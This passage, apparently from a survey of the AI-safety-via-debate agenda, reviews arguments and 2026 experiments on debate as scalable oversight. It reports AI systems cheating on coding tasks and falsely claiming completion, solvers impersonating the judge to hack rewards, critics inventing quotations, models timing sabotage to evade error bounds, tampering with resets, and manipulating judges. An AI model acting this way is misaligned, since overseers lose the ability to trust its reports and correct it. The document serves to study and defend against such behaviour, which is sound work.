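Irving broadly agreed. He suggested that a protocol could report uncertainty when the questions it puts to judges differ too much from those people normally answer, and that developers could replace some human judgements with formal specifications. Dai doubted the second idea because formal solutions to philosophical problems tend to look good at first but turn out to be flawed. Irving answered that Newtonian physics is wrong but works across a large domain. Dai replied that an AI system relying on Newtonian physics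 for every physics question would be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries.

Irving responded that debaters may find it easier to show that a question lies outside a theory's limits than to teach people the better theory. The system would then decline to answer, even when the debaters knew the answer. He accepted that this restricts what people can use AI for, and that the restriction would be fatal in a world where only the better theory is good enough to compete. His reply turns much of Dai's objection from a safety problem into a usefulness problem, provided that judges can tell when a question lies outside a theory's limits, which they could get wrong.

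*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a protocol based on Irving's assumption that people get a small, unknown share of questions wrong. If that share is at most 1%, the opponent in a debate may overwrite the human answers to up to 1% of all possible questions. The first debater can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors that small. The list of overwritten answers would be too long for the opponent to write out, so the protocol freezes a copy of the opponent and asks it about each question as it comes up.

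It is hard to decide what the 1% should be a fraction of. Debaters might steer every argument towards strange questions, and people could get all of those wrong while still getting 99% of everyday questions right. Letting the opponent overwrite answers protects against this, but Dai pointed out that it also gives the opponent a lot of power. If judges could say whether any computer program will eventually stop, the answers that bear on one program would be a tiny share of the total, so the opponent could overwrite all of them. Research questions about AI may be a similarly small share of the questions people ordinarily answer, in which case the honest debater could rarely win.

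Dai also asked how anyone could set the percentage without knowing the right answers. Irving proposed comparing ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that take longer. If that isn't possible, developers could raise the allowance until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". This would show how much protection is possible without stalling the system, but not how often people are wrong.

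### Training that never stops

A model that was honest in training could behave differently in use, either because the questions have changed or because it was faking. The sketch proposes to keep training the models during deployment. The oracle's answers and the agent's actions all go through debate, and the developers retrain the models at regular intervals with the same rewards as before, so a model could not wait for training to end before acting dishonestly.

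The evidence for the third claim is mostly operational. Developers must update the models often enough and make sure that every running copy gets the update. They must also show that the agent won't interfere. A co-author of the sketch later acknowledged in the comments that the agent might tamper with the training process inside its own datacentre.

Retraining corrects a model only after it has acted, so the argument holds only in low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions do little damage. Buhl and colleagues put the total loss over T decisions at order ck√T + cε′T, where c is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining. When T grows a hundredfold, the first term grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision from late correction falls. The second term, which comes from mistakes that debate doesn't catch, grows a hundredfold, and retraining with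 the same judges won't remove it.

### How many errors the setting can absorb

Nobody knows where the judges fail, so the fourth claim assumes the worst case, in which a hostile and competent system chose every remaining error. The argument is that sabotage takes several bad actions in one run, and that the agent can't take that many without being caught.

In an example with invented numbers, the error rate is ε = 0.001, a run consists of 1,000 actions, and sabotage takes 10 bad ones. The agent makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in a run is about one in ten million. But a limit on the average error rate does not make errors independent. Over 100 runs the agent takes 100,000 actions, and the limit allows 100 errors. A system that chooses when to err could behave perfectly in 90 runs and make 10 errors in each of the other 10, enough to sabotage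 each one.

The sketch has two defences against this. Staff reset the agent and the datacentre after each run, so one run cannot pass plans to the next. A version of the model trained to assess papers also debates the finished paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time.

Neither defence is enough. Buhl and colleagues noted that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they all use the same model. For example, a model disposed to sabotage any research on detecting deception would do so in every such run, even with no memory of the others. Repeated checks also add little if the same flaw misleads the judge each time. The fourth claim requires a limit on errors within each run, or each kind of run, but the first three claims only limit the average.

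The fourth claim also drew a simpler criticism. A commenter expected the debaters, the simulated judge or all of them together to persuade a person to let them out. The commenter also doubted that two superhuman debaters would convey subtle truths to a judge when they could compete to manipulate the judge instead. One author agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch, and that the sketch had paid too little attention to the chance that the deployment rules would not hold.

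The author called this part a stop-gap because the team ultimately wanted to cover high-stakes settings, but was more optimistic than the commenter about a period in which other controls stop escapes and debate catches subtler sabotage. The author was unsure about manipulation, but thought recursive debate favours honesty because a debater can lose over a single manipulative step and can't hide it among many other claims.

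### High-stakes settings and honest mistakes

In a high-stakes setting, a single bad action could be catastrophic. The fourth claim then fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues expected this to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They tentatively suggested that developers could hold debates over many candidate actions before the system takes any of them, which would reduce the risk without removing it. They also suggested that methods for finding bad contexts might produce test cases realistic enough to show how a model will behave once deployed.

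More immediately, they hoped that early, carefully contained systems could do the alignment research needed for later ones. A commenter who liked the plan advised the team to decide in advance what to ask such a system, because it could also speed up work on more powerful AI and there might not be much time.

The sketch concentrates on deliberate sabotage, but using AI systems for alignment research raises another problem. Three of the sketch's four authors took it up a year later with their AISI colleague Aleksandr Bowkis. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if the research agents have no hidden aims, they could lead people to deploy a dangerous system. In the plan it examines, each generation of AI agents helps estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is too optimistic, people may discover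 the mistake only after deploying the system.

Much of this research consists of judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Training agents on human approval teaches them to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test what the test is for. Current errors are often easier to spot. Bowkis and colleagues cited results from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples.

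Correct research can also mislead if people combine it badly. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to produce more of these hidden dependencies than human researchers do, and to write papers faster than people can trace the dependencies.

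Bowkis and colleagues concluded that existing forms of debate may not solve this. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that experts disagree on, though it helps if those are easier than the original question. Combining the answers is harder, because they are probabilities that depend on one another, whereas debate usually treats an argument as a chain of deductions.

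The corrected version of prover-estimator debate partly addresses this point, since its estimator can represent a shared assumption. But its guarantee is of little use for a large body of research with many subclaims. Bowkis and colleagues suggested having one agent condense the research into a few new studies. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its success would measure how much the condensed version had kept.

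## What experiments on debate have shown

When UK AISI's Alignment Team published its agenda, most of the evidence on debate came from experiments using QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading comprehension questions about long passages such as short stories. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only the question, the possible answers and whatever the debaters quoted. This difference in access represented the difference in ability between a superhuman system and the people overseeing it.

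### The record up to 2024

The first results were discouraging. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people argue for right and wrong answers over one or two turns, and the arguments did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tried longer exchanges between skilled debaters from New York University. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debate was not effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

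Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024. They sampled several arguments at each turn and kept the one that a judge model rated most convincing. After these debates, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had no help. Accuracy also rose as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive, but the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* identified a problem with that comparison: the AI judge accepted the lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer in half the cases, such a judge will be right about half the time, however good the arguments are.

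Two groups also trained their debaters. In 2023 Anthropic trained debaters and a judge together, all from versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned a Llama model on debates against itself and used a judge trained to give calibrated probabilities. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but training consultants to persuade did not have this effect.

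All these gains came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on a wider range of tasks, adding mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently produce better answers than the judge gave alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. When the passage is hidden from the judge, each debater has a reason to quote the lines that favour its side, which gives the judge evidence it would otherwise lack. The judge may do better because it has read more of the story, without getting better at checking arguments. Overseers of a superhuman system will often have the opposite problem, since they may have all the evidence and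 still be unable to follow it.

### Why the agenda's supporters wanted better experiments

Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in their safety case sketch that the gains had not carried over to settings with little or no hidden information. Most of the positive results also came from one dataset, and the debates lasted a few turns at most, whereas the theory relies on debaters working down through many levels of subclaims.

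Irving went further in the comments on his and Brown-Cohen's post about prover-estimator debate. He said the experiments that followed the human debates of 2020 had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments, so researchers had not done enough work on the problem's details. Barnes blamed the goal of beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Barnes preferred fewer debates with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and wanted researchers to ask whether the judge gets the right answer with very high reliability. None of the results above, including the 88% for human judges, would meet that standard.

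Arcadia Alignment, the research group that Pfau has mentored, noted that most published experiments test whether a debate helps a judge reach a better verdict. The 2018 paper instead proposed debate as a way to train the debaters. Most of the earlier studies also assigned each debater a side, which forced one of them to defend a falsehood. The original game never does this, and the assigned sides meant the studies could not show whether training makes a model choose true answers more often.

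### Whether a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues removed both the hidden text and the assigned sides. One model attempted a programming problem or a grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A critic, another copy of that model, decided whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker judge then saw the whole problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

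Their score, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last column below comes from the team's own account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal). It gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts that followed some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
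|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. One programming problem required building a tree with a given total of subtree sizes. The proposed solution treated a total as impossible only if it was less than n, the number of nodes. Without the critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and accepted the solution. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of 3, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected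 the solution.

In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, incorrectly replied that the code handled zero as a special case, and accepted the solution with high confidence.

Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table, since a simpler prompt cut the Qwen improvement from 14.0 points to 7.3. The critic also received no reward for opposing the solution. The experiment therefore supports asking a capable model for a second opinion, but it did not test a critic rewarded only for winning.

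In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges and assigned sides. They recruited 507 people for five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). A group of judges with weighted votes did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

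AI judges gave mixed results. When not prompted to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The contrast in the title partly reflects the models' much higher accuracy than the people's before the debates. The people's 57.6% is only a little better than guessing between two answers. It shows that debate can move people in the right direction, but far less reliably than Barnes had asked for or a safety case would need.

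### Training debaters against a judge

In 2026 two teams trained debaters on competition mathematics, where they could check the final answers but did not use them as rewards in the debates. Wells and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model propose solutions and criticise them, and an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model judge the result. The proposer's accuracy ended between those of a model trained by consultancy and one trained directly on the correct answers. But the critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the proposer, then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

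The proposer could keep improving because the reward only has to favour correct solutions on average. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones is poor, but it still rewards correct solutions more often. The comparison between methods used only one training run of each, and the team had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a more capable model on harder problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict supplies the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained learns to get a high reward without doing the task well. The team used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the solver and the smaller Flash Lite as the judge, and kept the judge fixed during training. In the debate version,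 the solver's model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. It added comments impersonating the judge or a critic to its solutions, for example declaring that the judge was convinced. By 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% it did so almost always. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, these tricks did not become common, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth about as closely as before.

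Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more, because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when a model has started to get worse and so cannot stop training at the right time.

This result depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and protocols, debate training will lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem here but left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. This is a serious drawback for a method meant to reveal mistakes that people would miss.

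The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations and claim that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy almost back to the level of the standard debate, although the solver resorted to capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals had added nothing in early runs with the stronger judge, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found in experiments without training.

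In another test, the team gave the critic fixed solutions and rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to classify the solutions accurately when it acted as the judge. This challenges the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because an honest debater can know that a solution is wrong and still fail to persuade the judge.

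Mathematics may be an awkward subject for testing that idea. The judge had to rule only on the final answer, which can be right even when a step in the solution is flawed. A judge who accepts the critic's point therefore still has to work out the answer independently. Elasky and colleagues had the same difficulty in pilot debates on mathematics, where models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps.

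### Does the critic need training?

The original case for debate depends on competition making each side better at exposing the other's mistakes. Arcadia Alignment tested whether this improvement is necessary. The group sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then selected the ones that did best with the judge instead of training models. Choosing the best of more samples imitates stronger training, and the group could do this separately for each side. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a smaller Qwen model as the judge, on 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. It cost about $500 a question.

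Without a critic, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly reduced accuracy on the programming questions. Adding an ordinary prompted critic fixed this, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. In a follow-up analysis, seeing many critiques did help, mainly because their average was more reliable than any one of them. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming questions and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

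Kenton and colleagues found the opposite. In their early runs, critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than no critic at all, and the team concluded that training both together is essential. The difference may come from the methods, since selection picks among answers a model would already give to one question, while training can teach a model a trick that works on every question. A fixed critic may not be able to counter such a trick. Arcadia Alignment named this as a limitation of its own method. Kenton's result is closer to how developers would use debate, but the paper gives few details of the runs with fixed critics.

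One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows that a critique can convince the judge with a false calculation. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. The winning critique tested the formula from a starting point with one neighbour on each side, and gave the correct answer as 4 and the formula's answer as 6. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one neighbour and reaching the other takes four more on average. The formula was still wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict.

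### The agenda's untested questions

The 2026 experiments are the agenda's first substantial evidence on training with a weaker judge and no hidden text. They provide less evidence about the theory behind the agenda's preferred protocol, because in most of them the judge could read a whole solution and a short exchange about it, and there was no tree of subclaims in which a debater could hide a flaw.

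In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to carry out prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions from QuALITY, and larger models supplied the correct verdicts on subclaims. Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% and the prover barely changed during training. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

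Guan and Hou concluded that the failure was structural and not just a matter of scale, because training may not be able to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory. That could be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The prover hardly changed, so it had not responded to the incentives, and the small models struggled to break down claims at all. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on the correct verdicts, which departs from the protocol's zero-sum reward. Their debates were shallow, and they did not measure obfuscation.

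*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) presents a theoretical version of the same concern. In its example, one debater responds to another's proposals and tries to minimise its worst-case losses. Since the responder loses every round in the worst case whatever it does, every strategy counts as optimal, and this goal gives it no reason to argue well. Minimising regret, the gap between a debater's losses and those of the best strategy in hindsight, leads to few mistakes in the same example. The choice of training objective can therefore matter as much as the rules of the debate.

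There is now some evidence on exploration hacking too, since Brown and colleagues found that longer debates slowed the recovery of models told to underperform. There is much less evidence on stability. When UK AISI opened its grant fund, it said it knew of no earlier experiments on how small changes affect oversight protocols. None of the 2026 experiments described here measured these effects or tested whether people can tell if the pieces of evidence behind a stable argument are independent.

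Obfuscated arguments also remain largely untested with current models, although the agenda called for a dataset of them. Competition problems with short solutions leave little room for such arguments, so a critic's success on them is weak evidence about whether the problem Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 would return.
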